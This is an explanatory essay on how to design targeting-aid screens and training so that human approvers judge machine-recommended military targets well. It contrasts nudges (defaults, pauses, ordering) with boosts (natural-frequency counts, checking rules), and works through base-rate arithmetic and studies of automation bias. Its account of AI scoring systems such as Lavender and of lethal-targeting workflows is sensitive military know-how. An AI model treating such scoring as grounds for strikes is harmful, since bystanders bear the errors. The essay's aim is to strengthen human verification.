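# Boosting or Nudging the People Who Approve Machine-Recommended Targets

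## Machine-recommended targets, nudges and boosts

A targeting aid is software that detects, scores or ranks possible military targets and presents them to an approver, the commander or officer who decides whether the force may attack a given target. The aid leaves that decision to the approver, whereas an autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without human intervention.

Designers have two broad ways to help approvers accept or reject a machine's recommended targets for good reasons. They can arrange the screen so that approvers tend to choose well, which behavioural scientists call nudging, or build approvers' own skill in judging the recommendations, which is called boosting. Both ideas developed in civilian public policy, around pension plans and medical tests, and almost no study has compared them directly in targeting. Most evidence on their effects comes from other military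 tasks or from civilian life.

### How a target reaches the approver

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, divides the work of decision support software into describing, forecasting and recommending. The software may filter and flag information, predict enemy troop movements, or nominate targets. A nomination is one possible target that the software puts forward for approval, rejection or further checking.

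The process begins with detection. Computer-vision models search drone video or satellite images for shapes that resemble the examples in their training data. In the Maven Smart System, a US platform that every Marine Corps command can now use according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, each find appears inside a yellow box on the user's screen, as a Washington think tank explains in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

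The next step is scoring, and its best-known public description concerns Lavender, a system that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza. Wolf (2025) uses Lavender as an illustration in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* but warns that the facts remain in dispute. On that account, the software rated most residents from 1 to 100 and flagged anyone above a set threshold as a suspected member of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Someone has to choose such a threshold before any approver looks at a name. A lower threshold catches more fighters but also more people who are not fighters.

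Software may rank nominated targets by something other than certainty. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders can have software list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. A vehicle at the top of such a list may be there because of how much it would matter if it were real, so approvers would be wrong to assume that the top target is the most certain one.

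The list then appears on a screen. Talbert (2026), in the commentary *The Triage Trap*, imagines a crowded targeting screen and aircraft with minutes of fuel left. The software highlights one building, and the choice narrows to that building. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, object for a similar reason to the view that decision aids merely assist. On their reading of the reports from Gaza, the software already plays a part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets.

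The approver can now approve the nomination, reject it, or hold it for more checking. This choice is part of a longer procedure, which the international lawyer Aurel Sari describes in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). In NATO's targeting cycle, staff discover and develop a target, check the intelligence behind it and validate it as a lawful military objective. They "nominate" it only after these steps, so NATO uses the word for a later step than the software's first suggestion. Just before the strike, operators must also confirm that what they are about to hit is the target on the list. When targets appear at short notice, the force applies the same criteria in a faster sequence.

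Under the law of war, anyone who plans an attack or orders one must first take every feasible step to verify that its target is military. Sari divides this duty into gathering information, judging its reliability, classifying the object in law, and confirming that the particular object fits that classification. Someone may know that rocket launchers are lawful targets and still not know whether the shape on the screen is a launcher or, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van. Blanchard and Bruun point out that a decision aid's mistake about such an object leads to harm only if a person both believes it and acts on it.

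### Steering behaviour and building competence

Choice architecture is the way options are presented, through their order, defaults, wording and the effort each one takes. *Nudging and Boosting Financial Decisions* (Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, 2019) describes it as the external context in which people decide. A cafeteria has a choice architecture even if nobody planned it, because some dish has to be at eye level.

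A nudge is a change in choice architecture that steers people towards an option without removing the others or changing incentives much. This definition is from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who added that people must be able to avoid a nudge easily and cheaply. Pension enrolment is the standard civilian example. When US employers began to enrol new staff automatically, leaving them free to opt out, participation among new hires rose from 49% to 86%, according to a 2001 finding cited in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026). This worked without teaching staff anything about saving, because people tend to stay with the default.

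A boost is an intervention that builds or draws on a person's own competence so that they can decide better by their own standards. Herzog and Hertwig (2025), in *Boosting*, give a medical example. Suppose 10% of a clinic's walk-in patients have sepsis. Fever, chills and skin lesions appear in 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it. The chance that a patient with these symptoms has sepsis is easier to work out with counts than with percentages. Out of 100 patients, 10 have sepsis, and 8 of them show the symptoms. Of the other 90, 9 show them too. So 8 of the 17 patients with symptoms, or 47%, have sepsis. Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies.

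Nudges are meant to change behaviour and boosts to build competence. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff suggest telling them apart by removing the intervention. If people go back to what they did before, it was probably a nudge; if the new behaviour lasts, it was more likely a boost. In one study they cite, a computer tutorial taught people to turn probabilities into counts themselves, and the skill had not faded 15 weeks later.

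The test does not always separate boosts from nudges. A clinic that prints the counts on a leaflet helps its patients reason, but only while they have the leaflet. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff call this a short-term boost and concede that it largely overlaps with what Sunstein calls an educative nudge, such as a warning or a nutrition label. The contrast is clearest between a default, which works without any thought from the chooser, and a trained skill, which the chooser keeps from one screen to the next.

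### Whose decision it is

Authorship is the degree to which a decision comes from the approver's own understanding, reasons and judgement. Two officers can approve a strike on the same vehicle with very different degrees of authorship. One approves it because the vehicle's score is 94. The other can say which feature marks the vehicle as a launcher, why it makes sense to strike now, and what would have changed her mind.

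Some steering is compatible with this. *Self++* (2026), a civilian design paper about AI in virtual and augmented reality, links users' sense of authorship to their ability to recognise, contest and revise how a system shapes their choices. By that standard, a default that the approver knows about and can switch off does less damage than a hidden one. This standard may be hard to meet in practice. The legal researcher Anna Greipl argues in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) that military aids frame decisions and steer action, often without the user noticing.

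In civilian policy, the person who is nudged is usually the one who benefits. A new employee nudged into a pension plan gets the pension, so defenders of nudging can say that it serves the chooser's own goals. This doesn't hold for targeting, where an approver's error may harm a driver who has never seen the screen and has no say in its design.

Authorship matters here for reasons that have little to do with the approver's dignity. The driver would surely rather be saved by a well-placed default than killed by a thoughtful officer's decision, and any account that values the approver's autonomy above the driver's survival is wrong. Authorship matters because the duty to verify falls on people, and an officer can answer properly only for reasons she actually had. It also matters because a default protects the driver only in situations its designer foresaw. In other situations, he depends on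 whether the person at the screen understands what she is looking at.

*Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight in safety-critical tasks outside targeting, explains how the two aims can conflict. Support that restricts an overseer's options can make the outcome safer but undermine the genuine moral responsibility that was the reason for having an overseer. In the study's experiment, a simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving participants six, four, two or one to choose from. That goes further than a nudge, which leaves every option open.

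### Two opposite errors

Automation bias means relying on a machine more than is warranted. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) separates errors of commission, where the user acts on bad guidance, from errors of omission, where the user fails to act because the machine raised no alert. An approver makes an error of commission by clearing a strike on the ice-cream van because of its high score, and an error of omission by never looking at a launcher because the aid did not flag it.

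Algorithm aversion, the opposite error, is rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have been better. Distrusting a machine can lead people to attack when they should have held back. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgement.

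Reducing one error need not increase the other, since a well-calibrated approver makes neither. But a better machine alone is not enough. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review from outside targeting, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. After a long run of good advice, users have little reason to keep checking.

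Approvers can also lean towards distrust. *Black Box Warfare*, a targeting experiment presented in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), gave 2,015 Israeli military personnel a replica of a real targeting aid. They showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage, but less when the advice came with an explanation. No lives depended on their answers, and people may be more careful in front of researchers than on a night shift. Even so, a design meant only to make approvers more suspicious may address the wrong problem.

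### An invented example: twelve vehicles

This case and its numbers are invented. An armed force is looking for mobile rocket launchers in farm country full of lorries. The aid has flagged twelve vehicles and lists them from the highest score, 94, to the lowest, 61, with a small picture beside each. Every row has three buttons: approve, reject and hold. The cursor rests on "approve". The approver has six minutes before the aircraft must turn back, or thirty seconds a vehicle.

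This screen already steers approvers by listing the vehicles that look most like targets first, when attention is freshest, and by making approval the option that takes the least effort. Designers can't remove the choice architecture, because the rows have to come in some order.

A nudging redesign changes three things. Each vehicle starts on "hold", so a row the approver never reaches stays unapproved. Doubtful cases, where the sensors disagree, come first, while there is still time to look at them. The "approve" button stays disabled for ten seconds after the approver opens a row, so approving all twelve vehicles would mean waiting for two of the six minutes. This forced pause is a borderline case under Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge, because the approver cannot skip it.

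Who sets the pause also matters. Herzog and Hertwig describe a civilian phone app that makes people wait a few seconds before opening a distracting program, which cut such openings by 57% after six weeks. The users chose the delay themselves, and Herzog and Hertwig count that as a boost.

A boosting redesign leaves the buttons and the order alone and removes the scores. In their place stands one line: of 585 vehicles that the aid flagged in this kind of country, 90 turned out to be launchers. That is about 15 in 100, or roughly two of the twelve on the screen if today's list resembles the earlier ones. An approver who had read "94" as "94% certain" now has something better to reason with. She also brings a short checking rule from training:

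1. Does a second source, independent of the aid's camera, show a launcher? If not, hold.
2. Are there signs of civilians close by? If so, hold.
3. Can she name the feature that makes this vehicle a launcher, without pointing to its rank? If not, reject. If she can, she may approve.

Psychologists call this kind of rule a fast-and-frugal tree. It consists of a few yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, any of which can settle the decision.

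If both approvers move to a unit that still has the old screen, they lose the "hold" default and the pause. They also lose the line about the 585 vehicles, a short-term boost whose benefit lasts only if training has also taught the approver to work out such counts herself. She can still ask the three questions in the new unit.

Neither redesign protects against both errors. Starting every row on "hold" helps an approver who trusts the aid too much, but one who already distrusts it may leave a real launcher on hold and still able to fire. The count can also mislead an approver who takes 90 in 585 as grounds for rejecting the whole list.

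If each approver strikes the same two vehicles and leaves the other ten alone, which redesign leaves that decision more the approver's own? And how much time does each redesign take, both during the six minutes at the screen and in training beforehand?

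## The case for building the approver's competence

Advocates of boosting believe that people can judge well with little time and information if they have suitable tools. *Nudge Versus Boost* (Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig, 2015) traces boosting and nudging to rival schools of psychology. The paper is about patients, savers and other civilians, so each step of its argument needs to be tested again for officers who approve strikes.

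### Two views of the mind

Both schools start from Herbert Simon's point that real people lack the knowledge, time and computing power that classical economics assumes. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky then catalogued people's systematic errors, and nudging uses some of those errors. The other school, which includes the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, found that simple rules of thumb, in the settings they suit, can match or beat elaborate methods. On this view, many errors come from confusing information or from applying a good rule in the wrong setting, and training can correct both. Hertwig has contributed to this school, as the paper discloses.

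A study of cancer testing illustrates the difference between nudging and boosting. When researchers told people that a test would cut their risk of dying from a cancer by about a third, 80% said they would probably take it. Only 53% said so when told that the risk would fall from about 3 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, which is the same benefit. A nudger who wanted more people tested could use the first wording, while a booster would teach people to ask for the second.

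The schools also disagree about why defaults work. Thaler and Sunstein attribute their effect largely to inertia, while psychologists in Gigerenzer's camp think people read a default as a recommendation from whoever set it. At a targeting screen, a forced pause may help an approver who leaves the cursor on "approve" out of inertia, but one who takes the default as a sign that the staff have already checked the vehicle needs to be told that nobody has.

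Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff also draw on research into fire commanders, who often decide well under pressure by matching the scene to a pattern they have learned, without comparing options. Firefighting is civilian work, but it is closer to the work of a targeting cell than choosing a pension plan is. However, a fire commander soon sees whether the fire went out, while an approver may never learn whether the wreck was a launcher, so she can gain practice without becoming accurate.

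### Seven differences

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) separate the two approaches on seven dimensions. The comparison is between long-term boosts and nudges such as defaults.

| | Nudge | Long-term boost |
|---|---|---|
| Direct target | Behaviour | Competence |
| Research behind it | Studies of systematic error | Studies of what people do well despite their limits |
| How it works | Uses tendencies such as inertia, together with a changed setting | Adds skills, knowledge or decision tools, or reshapes the setting to support them |
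| View of the mind | A fast automatic system and a slow, effortful one | Abilities that training can change |
| After removal | The old behaviour returns | The effect should last |
| Ambition | Repair one mistake in one setting | Equip people for many settings |
| Ethics | May bypass awareness and choice | Has to be visible, and people can refuse it |

Short-term boosts, such as the line about the 585 vehicles, don't fit neatly in either column, and some nudges turn into boosts. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff note that a nudge repeated often enough can create a habit, so an approver who has had to pause for ten seconds for months may keep pausing after the requirement is removed.

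### Six rules for choosing

The argument for boosting has three steps. Designers often don't know what is right for the person choosing, so they will sometimes steer people wrongly. A skill avoids this problem, because people can see it, refuse it and use it elsewhere. Its effect can also outlast the programme that taught it. Hertwig (2017), in *When to consider boosting*, gives civilian policymakers six rules along these lines:

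1. If people lack the ability or motivation to learn, nudging is likely to be more efficient.
2. If the designer is unsure of people's goals, or those goals vary or conflict, boosting is less prone to error.
3. If a nudge works only while people are unaware of it, it is paternalistic and hard to reverse, and a boost may be more appropriate.
4. If governments or companies may not act in people's interests, boosting protects people better.
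5. If the behaviour should last and carry over to other settings, boosting has the advantage, other things being equal.
6. If one approach is likely to have serious unintended effects, consider the other.

Hertwig treats the first four rules as requirements that no other advantage can offset, and the last two as factors to weigh along with other benefits and drawbacks. He assumes that choices mainly affect the chooser. That is not true in targeting, so several of the rules apply differently there.

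### What the designer does not know

Patients' goals differ. A patient may sensibly accept screening for bowel cancer and decline it for prostate cancer, so a nudge towards every kind of screening would push some patients towards tests they have good reason to decline. Approvers have much less freedom to choose their goals. The law and their orders set most of those goals, and a designer can read both.

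The designer mainly lacks facts, such as whether a given vehicle is a launcher and who is standing near it. This is a weaker reason to prefer boosting, because a designer who knows she lacks these facts can set every row to "hold" by default, which requires no guess about the vehicle.

But a default of "hold" only postpones the decision. The law of war also forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and no default can settle that comparison in advance. Suppose a launcher beside a farmhouse is about to fire on a town. The approver's goals now conflict as Hertwig's second rule describes, because holding fire would also harm civilians. The boosters' first step is right in this case, since someone has to weigh the harm against the advantage at the time and should know how to do it.

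### Seeing, refusing and reusing a skill

Nudges can sometimes work without being noticed, but a boost cannot, because learning takes attention. Hertwig points out that people can notice a default or an ordering without noticing how it affects their choices. For example, an approver can see that her list has an order without realising that she examines the top rows more closely than the bottom ones.

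His third rule, though, counts only against nudges that must be hidden to work. A "hold" default would presumably work just as well on an approver who knew its purpose. A force can therefore satisfy this rule by explaining its screens to the people who use them, without teaching them any new skill.

Advocates of boosting argue that a boost respects autonomy because people can decline it, a moral contrast with nudging that the philosopher Luc Bovens has challenged. Soldiers, however, can't decline training. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff concede that a compulsory school course would similarly limit pupils' autonomy. In targeting this is no great loss, since nobody should be free to approve strikes without knowing what a score means, but it removes one of the main moral advantages claimed for boosting. A trained approver does still decide for herself, vehicle by vehicle, how to apply what she knows.

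The fact that skills can be reused is a better argument for boosting in the military, where officers change posts and screens. A nudge works only where it is in place. In Hertwig's example, redesigning a school cafeteria does nothing about the snacks that pupils buy on the way home. But a skill an officer learns in one post may not help her in the next. Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, favour boosting but acknowledge that training on a simple task rarely helps with more complex real-life problems.

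The form of the training seems to matter a good deal. In a study from the Dominican Republic that Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff describe, some small business owners learned to keep business and household money in separate drawers and to move cash between them only with a written IOU. They then kept better accounts, while owners who took a standard accounting course showed no significant change. An approver may likewise get more from a few checks tied to her actual work than from a course in probability theory, but this is an analogy and would need to be tested in a trial.

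The best evidence for lasting effects comes from the tutorial, less than two hours long, that taught people to turn probabilities into counts. Hertwig reports that people who instead learned Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, could also solve new problems, but they retained the skill less well. None of these people faced the time pressure of approving a target while an aircraft runs low on fuel.

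Durability can also be a drawback. When a developer retrains the software, its false-alarm rate may change, leaving an approver who learned "about 15 in 100" with an outdated number. The designer, by contrast, can correct a default on every screen overnight. Training should therefore teach approvers to ask for and use the current count rather than remember an old one.

### Tired approvers and interested designers

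Officers can surely learn these skills, but Hertwig's first rule raises doubt about whether they will be in a fit state to use them when needed. He favours nudges where people's mental resources are badly depleted, as an approver's may be towards the end of a night shift. But he adds that people in this state are unlikely to override a default that doesn't suit the case. A tired approver therefore needs a default that does little harm if she leaves it unchanged, which is usually "hold" rather than "approve".

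The fourth rule applies to targeting even if nobody has bad intentions. A supplier may want to show that its software speeds up strikes, and a headquarters may count targets per day. Hertwig also cites a theoretical model in which policymakers leave a bias uncorrected, even though everyone would gain from correcting it, because they may want to use it later. He says it is unclear how far real policymakers behave this way. A headquarters that had tuned its screens for speed would have a motive to leave its approvers' biases uncorrected.

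Fear of blame also distorts decisions, and teaching approvers statistics doesn't remove it. Hertwig describes doctors who order unnecessary tests because they are afraid of being sued. An approver who rejects a vehicle with a score of 94 will have to explain herself if it later fires rockets, but if she approves it, she can point to the score. In a force that investigates every civilian death, she may instead feel more pressure to reject.

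In medicine, Hertwig proposes training patients to question what their doctors tell them. Nobody can train the driver of an ice-cream van to question a decision to target him. A boost protects him only if the approver uses it on his behalf, and this seems to be the most serious gap between the theory and its military use.

The sixth rule concerns unintended effects, which either design could have. People nudged into a healthy lunch may feel entitled to eat more later in the day. An approver who has waited out a ten-second pause may likewise feel that she has done her checking, and a trained one may grow overconfident. Hertwig leaves the size of such effects for experiments to determine.

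Herzog and Hertwig have since turned the rules into a checklist. Boosting requires both ability and motivation. Nudging is "questionable" if the answer to any of six questions is yes, such as whether people have conflicting goals or whether the aim is lasting behaviour. By that standard almost every nudge in targeting is questionable, which is too strict for decisions about other people's lives. If a "hold" default prevents a wrong strike, the force should keep it, even if a training course might be much better in the long run.

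### Skill and surroundings

Hertwig's 2017 article avoided ranking nudging and boosting, but Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025) favour boosting in *Moving from nudging to boosting*. They want governments to abandon what they call the deficit model, which treats people as too biased and weak-willed to choose well. In one of their examples, UK officials expected the public to tire of pandemic restrictions and delayed stay-at-home measures until 23 March 2020, but adherence stayed high.

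The officials clearly underrated people's willingness to put up with hardship. But willingness is not enough to catch a machine's mistake in thirty seconds, since even an entirely conscientious approver can take a lorry for a launcher.

Their point that a skill helps only where the surroundings allow its use is more useful here. Knowing that fresh air limits infection is no help in a building whose windows don't open. Similarly, an approver who has learned to ask for a second source can't get one if her unit has only one drone. A force that takes boosting seriously has to supply the sensors and the time as well as the training, and must not penalise her for pressing "hold".

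Herzog and Hertwig warn policymakers against shifting responsibility from companies to individuals, according to *Boosting decision-making skills*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of their review. An armed force could easily make that mistake by training its approvers for an afternoon, leaving a bad screen unchanged, and blaming the approver for the next wrong strike.

### Explanations that steer and explanations that teach

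Many aids can explain their output, and the explanation may itself work as a nudge or a boost. Franklin (2022), in *The Influence of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes several kinds, which the hunt for launchers can illustrate:

- A local explanation picks out what counted in one case, for instance by highlighting the long tube on this vehicle's roof.
- A concept-based explanation puts the result in terms that people already use, such as "launch rail".
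- A global explanation shows which features matter to the software across all vehicles.
- A counterfactual explanation shows what would have changed the result: without the shadow beside it, this lorry would have scored 40.

Franklin proposes that local and concept-based explanations are closer to nudges, because they give the user a little relevant information at the moment of decision. Global and counterfactual explanations are closer to boosts, because they can teach the user what matters in the field and when the software tends to go wrong. For example, an approver who has seen the software mistake twenty shadows for launch tubes may start looking for shadows herself.

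Franklin also suggests how to test this classification. Doctors would look for pneumonia in X-rays with no AI, with AI alone, with AI and local explanations, or with AI and global explanations. Two weeks later, they would all do the task without AI. If their performance had not dropped, Franklin would infer that they had learned something. But doctors whose performance the AI never improved would show no drop either, so the AI groups' later scores should also beat those of the group that worked without AI from the start.

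The same design would suit a study of approvers. In the Israeli targeting experiment, explanations made military personnel less averse to the machine's advice, but either a nudge or a boost could produce that change. Only a later session without the aid would show whether the personnel had become better at judging targets.

Explanations of any kind warrant caution. Franklin cites a review of 241 papers on explanation methods, 32% of which contained no evaluation. In another study, people found more detailed explanations less useful and less trustworthy. Researchers have also built misleading explanations that raised experts' trust in a model.

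Herzog and Hertwig suggest instead replacing the opaque model with one simple enough for people to apply themselves. In one hospital example, machine learning produced a checklist that predicts a patient will return within 30 days if at least three of six items apply. Its error rate was 34%, compared with 33% and 37% for two more complex models. But such a checklist needs named entries, such as length of stay, which hospital records already contain and a drone image lacks until a person or a program has recognised the objects in it. A checklist could therefore replace the later stages of a targeting aid more easily than the detection itself.

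### Procedures that a machine works out

Software can also discover a good way to make decisions and teach it to people. Becker and colleagues treat a decision as a series of looks, each of which uncovers one piece of information and carries a penalty. The best procedure is the one that gives the highest value for the final choice minus the total penalty for looking. Reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error guided by a reward, finds such a procedure in a model of the task. A second program translates the result into a flowchart. The flowchart only shows people whether the step they are considering is allowed, so Becker and colleagues added a method that turns it into ordered instructions in plain language.

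The researchers first tested whether people follow written steps more easily than a flowchart. They recruited 42 people online and asked them to click on coloured points in a diagram according to a given strategy, over ten trials. Half had the flowchart and half had steps the researchers had written themselves. With the steps, 85.2% of clicks fitted the strategy, compared with 68.8% with the flowchart. People were also faster with the steps, taking 21.0 seconds a trial instead of 31.6. Their clicks would have earned an average of 6.6 points with the steps and 5.5 with the flowchart, but the sample was small and this difference may be due to chance. In a second experiment, automatically generated instructions improved people's performance at planning a road trip and choosing a mortgage.

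Saving ten seconds would matter to an approver who has thirty for each vehicle. But the first experiment measured how faithfully people followed instructions. To keep participants from using their own judgement, the researchers did not tell them that the numbers in the diagram stood for rewards, and docked their bonus for wrong clicks. A participant could get everything right without knowing why the strategy worked. An approver who followed such steps perfectly would be quick and consistent, but the decision would be no more her own than if she had simply obeyed the score.

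Becker and colleagues describe earlier work that comes closer to building a skill. An automated tutor praised people when they looked in the right place and made them wait when they didn't, with longer waits for worse mistakes. Afterwards, they planned better in a different environment. The wait resembles the ten-second pause on the "approve" button, but it depended on what people had done, so they could learn from it.

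Both methods need someone to set the reward. For a road trip, that can be the money saved. For a targeting aid, someone would have to state how many seconds of an aircraft's fuel are worth using to avoid one wrong strike, and how a wrong strike compares with a launcher that gets away. The software would derive its procedure from those figures. An approver trained in that procedure would be applying someone else's answer to the hardest question in the job, unless the force showed her the figures and let her dispute them.

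## Statistical literacy for reading target scores

The boosted screen's line about the 585 vehicles comes from a short calculation. An approver who can do this calculation knows how likely a flagged vehicle is to be a launcher and which facts would change that likelihood. An approver who can't do it may conclude from "the aid detects 90% of launchers" that any vehicle it flags is 90% likely to be one.

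### What a flag is worth

The 90% figure means that the aid flags 90 of every 100 launchers. But the approver needs to know how many of every 100 flagged vehicles are launchers. That also depends on how often the aid flags ordinary vehicles by mistake and on the base rate, which is the share of all observed vehicles that are launchers.

Suppose the aid observes 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. It correctly flags 90 of the launchers and wrongly flags 495 (5%) of the other 9,900 vehicles. So 90 of the 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct. The other vehicles are so common that a 5% error rate among them produces many more flags than the launchers do.

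Bayes' rule gives the same answer in probabilities. The upright bar means "given that":

P(launcher | flag) = P(flag | launcher) × P(launcher) ÷ [P(flag | launcher) × P(launcher) + P(flag | other) × P(other)]

With these numbers, that is 0.90 × 0.01 ÷ (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99), or 0.009 ÷ 0.0585, which is again about 15%.

Now suppose a rocket brigade has moved in and 2,000 of the 10,000 vehicles are launchers. The software still flags 90% of launchers and 5% of other vehicles. That gives 1,800 correct flags and 400 false ones, so about 82% of the 2,200 flags are correct.

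### Adding a radar check

Suppose a radar then checks each flagged vehicle. It passes 80% of launchers and 8% of other vehicles, and its errors are independent of the camera's. Of the flagged vehicles, 72 of the 90 launchers and about 40 of the 495 others pass. That leaves about 112 vehicles, of which 72, or about 65%, are launchers.

This calculation is quicker with odds. Before any check, the odds that a vehicle is a launcher are 1 to 99. The aid is 18 times as likely to flag a launcher as another vehicle (90% against 5%), and the radar is 10 times as likely to pass a launcher (80% against 8%). Multiplying the starting odds by 18 and then by 10 gives 180 to 99, which is again 65%.

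| Launchers among 10,000 vehicles | Vehicles flagged | Launchers among them | Share of flags that are right | Share right after the radar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 509 | 9 | 2% | 15% |
| 100 | 585 | 90 | 15% | 65% |
| 500 | 925 | 450 | 49% | 90% |
| 2,000 | 2,200 | 1,800 | 82% | 98% |

The radar check also rejects 18 real launchers. The aid had already missed 10, so 28 of the original 100 escape. Even at 65%, more than one strike in three would hit something other than a launcher if the approver struck everything that passed both checks.

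All this assumes that the two checks make separate mistakes. Suppose the camera's false alarms are mostly lorries carrying long steel pipes, and that pipes fool the radar too. In the worst case, the radar passes all 495 false alarms. Then only 72 of the 567 vehicles it passes are launchers, or 13%, which is slightly worse than with no radar. If the radar passes half of the 495, the figure is about 23%.

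The radar's published error rate would not show whether the radar and camera are wrong about the same vehicles. Eight per cent of 9,900 ordinary vehicles is 792, which could include every lorry the camera got wrong. Someone has to run both checks on the same vehicles to find out. The same doubt applies to two image models trained on the same pictures, or to an analyst who sees a score of 94 before watching the same video.

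### Do counts help people reason?

Doctors make the same mistake with medical tests. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) discusses a breast-screening problem in which 1% of women have cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it, so a woman who tests positive has a 7.8% chance of having cancer. In an earlier study the paper cites, 95 out of 100 physicians estimated the chance at between 70% and 80%.

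Gigerenzer and Hoffrage blame the form of the numbers. They imagine an experienced physician in a society without writing, who has seen 1,000 people. Ten had a disease, and 8 of those showed a symptom, as did 95 of the healthy people. When a new patient has the symptom, the physician needs only two numbers, 8 and 95, to estimate the chance that the patient has the disease. She can ignore the base rate because her tally already reflects it. A targeting unit could keep the same kind of tally, counting how many flagged vehicles turned out to be launchers and how many did not.

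To test the idea, they gave 15 problems to 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' rule. Each student attempted every problem twice, in different versions, a week apart. An answer counted only if the number was right and the student's notes showed a valid method. By this standard, students got 16% of answers right when the problems used probabilities and 46% when they used counts. When the problems gave only the figures needed for the answer, the rates were 28% and 50%.

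Some students who answered wrongly gave the detection rate, which is the "90% likely" mistake. Others subtracted the false-alarm rate from it, which for the targeting aid would give 85%. Neither mistake is possible on a screen that shows only "90 of 585". But with short problems of that kind, more than a fifth of the answers gave the hits as a share of everyone observed, which for the aid would be 90 in 10,000. It would therefore be better to leave the 10,000 off the screen.

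Counts work better than percentages of a group. In an experiment with 15 students, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found that wording such as "1% of women" worked no better than giving the probability that one woman has cancer. A training slide with "90% of launchers, 5% of other vehicles" would therefore probably do little good.

Counts help experts too. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that counts helped physicians in all four diagnostic tasks, but that even with counts, physicians reached the correct answer only 46% of the time.

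Later research is less encouraging about how many people succeed. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, set out to reconcile twenty years of experiments. In their full meta-analysis, published in 2017, 4% of people solved the problems when given probabilities and 24% did when given natural frequencies, which still left about three-quarters failing.

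Presenting probabilities as counts may not help the people who most need it. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009), a study of 342 college students, found that counts mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. A force that relied on counts would have to check that its approvers could use them.

A test of this skill would also have to measure speed. The Salzburg students took an average of 73 minutes over their first 15 problems, or almost five minutes each. The approver with twelve vehicles has thirty seconds for each one, so she should not be doing the sum for the first time at the screen.

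For a single flag, printing "15%" would be quicker than having the approver do the arithmetic, and probably safer. But an approver who only reads the figure can't tell how a radar pass should change it, or notice that it came from another region with ten times as many launchers. She would rely on the printed 15% much as she once relied on the 94. Understanding the arithmetic matters most when something has changed since the figure was calculated.

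That is the argument for teaching people to build the counts themselves. The main test of such teaching is a short computer tutorial that Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer published in 2001. Its effects lasted longer than those of lessons in Bayes' rule.

Ruscio found a similar pattern with 113 students in *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*. Some learned Bayes' rule, while others learned to use a two-by-two table, a grid or a tree of counts. All the groups did equally well on new problems straight after the lesson, but four weeks later the students who had learned Bayes' rule solved fewer than the others. A military school that tested its officers only on the last day of the course would miss this difference.

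All of these studies are civilian, and they use well-defined problems with every necessary number supplied. They show that the skill can be taught, though it is far from universal. They provide little evidence about whether an approver would use it without being given a problem to solve.

### Telling soldiers how reliable an aid is

Some military experiments on combat identification, which means telling enemies from friends and bystanders, come closer. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands published one set in 2009, and Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson followed with work on displays, published as a journal article in 2011. Bryant's *Combat Identification (15au)* (2009) summarises this research for the Canadian defence department, which sponsored it.

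The aid in these experiments simulated a rifle-mounted device that sends a laser query to a person in the soldier's sights. A friendly soldier's helmet unit replies. If no reply comes, the person may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose unit has failed. The soldier therefore faces a base-rate problem, because the meaning of a missing reply depends on who is in the area.

The researchers measured how often participants shot enemies and how often they shot friends. From these rates they calculated how well each participant told the two apart and how ready they were to shoot. Because the researchers had set the share of enemies and the payoffs for right and wrong decisions, they could also calculate the best level of readiness for each condition. Comparing a participant's readiness with that level showed whether they relied on the aid too much or too little.

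Participants were poor at estimating the aid's reliability from experience. They relied on it to the extent that they trusted it, but their trust did not match its actual accuracy. When the researchers told them the true reliability, their trust and reliance became appropriate. This is direct evidence from a military task that giving people one accurate figure can improve how they use an aid, without teaching them statistics.

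Participants also became better at telling friend from enemy when the display used a symbol that faded and broke up as the aid's reliability fell. They relied on the aid more appropriately when one display combined its reliability with its identification than when the two appeared separately. The faded symbol is partly a nudge, since it can make someone hesitate without her knowing how often the aid is wrong. The results do not show how much of the improvement came from understanding the aid's reliability and how much came from being nudged.

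These simulations had one soldier decide whether to fire at a figure in front of him. An approver at headquarters has more time and more sources, but sees the target only through those sources. The basic finding, that people misjudge an aid's reliability unless someone tells them how reliable it is, probably also applies to approvers, but the advantage of a fading symbol may not.

### Showing what the software doesn't know

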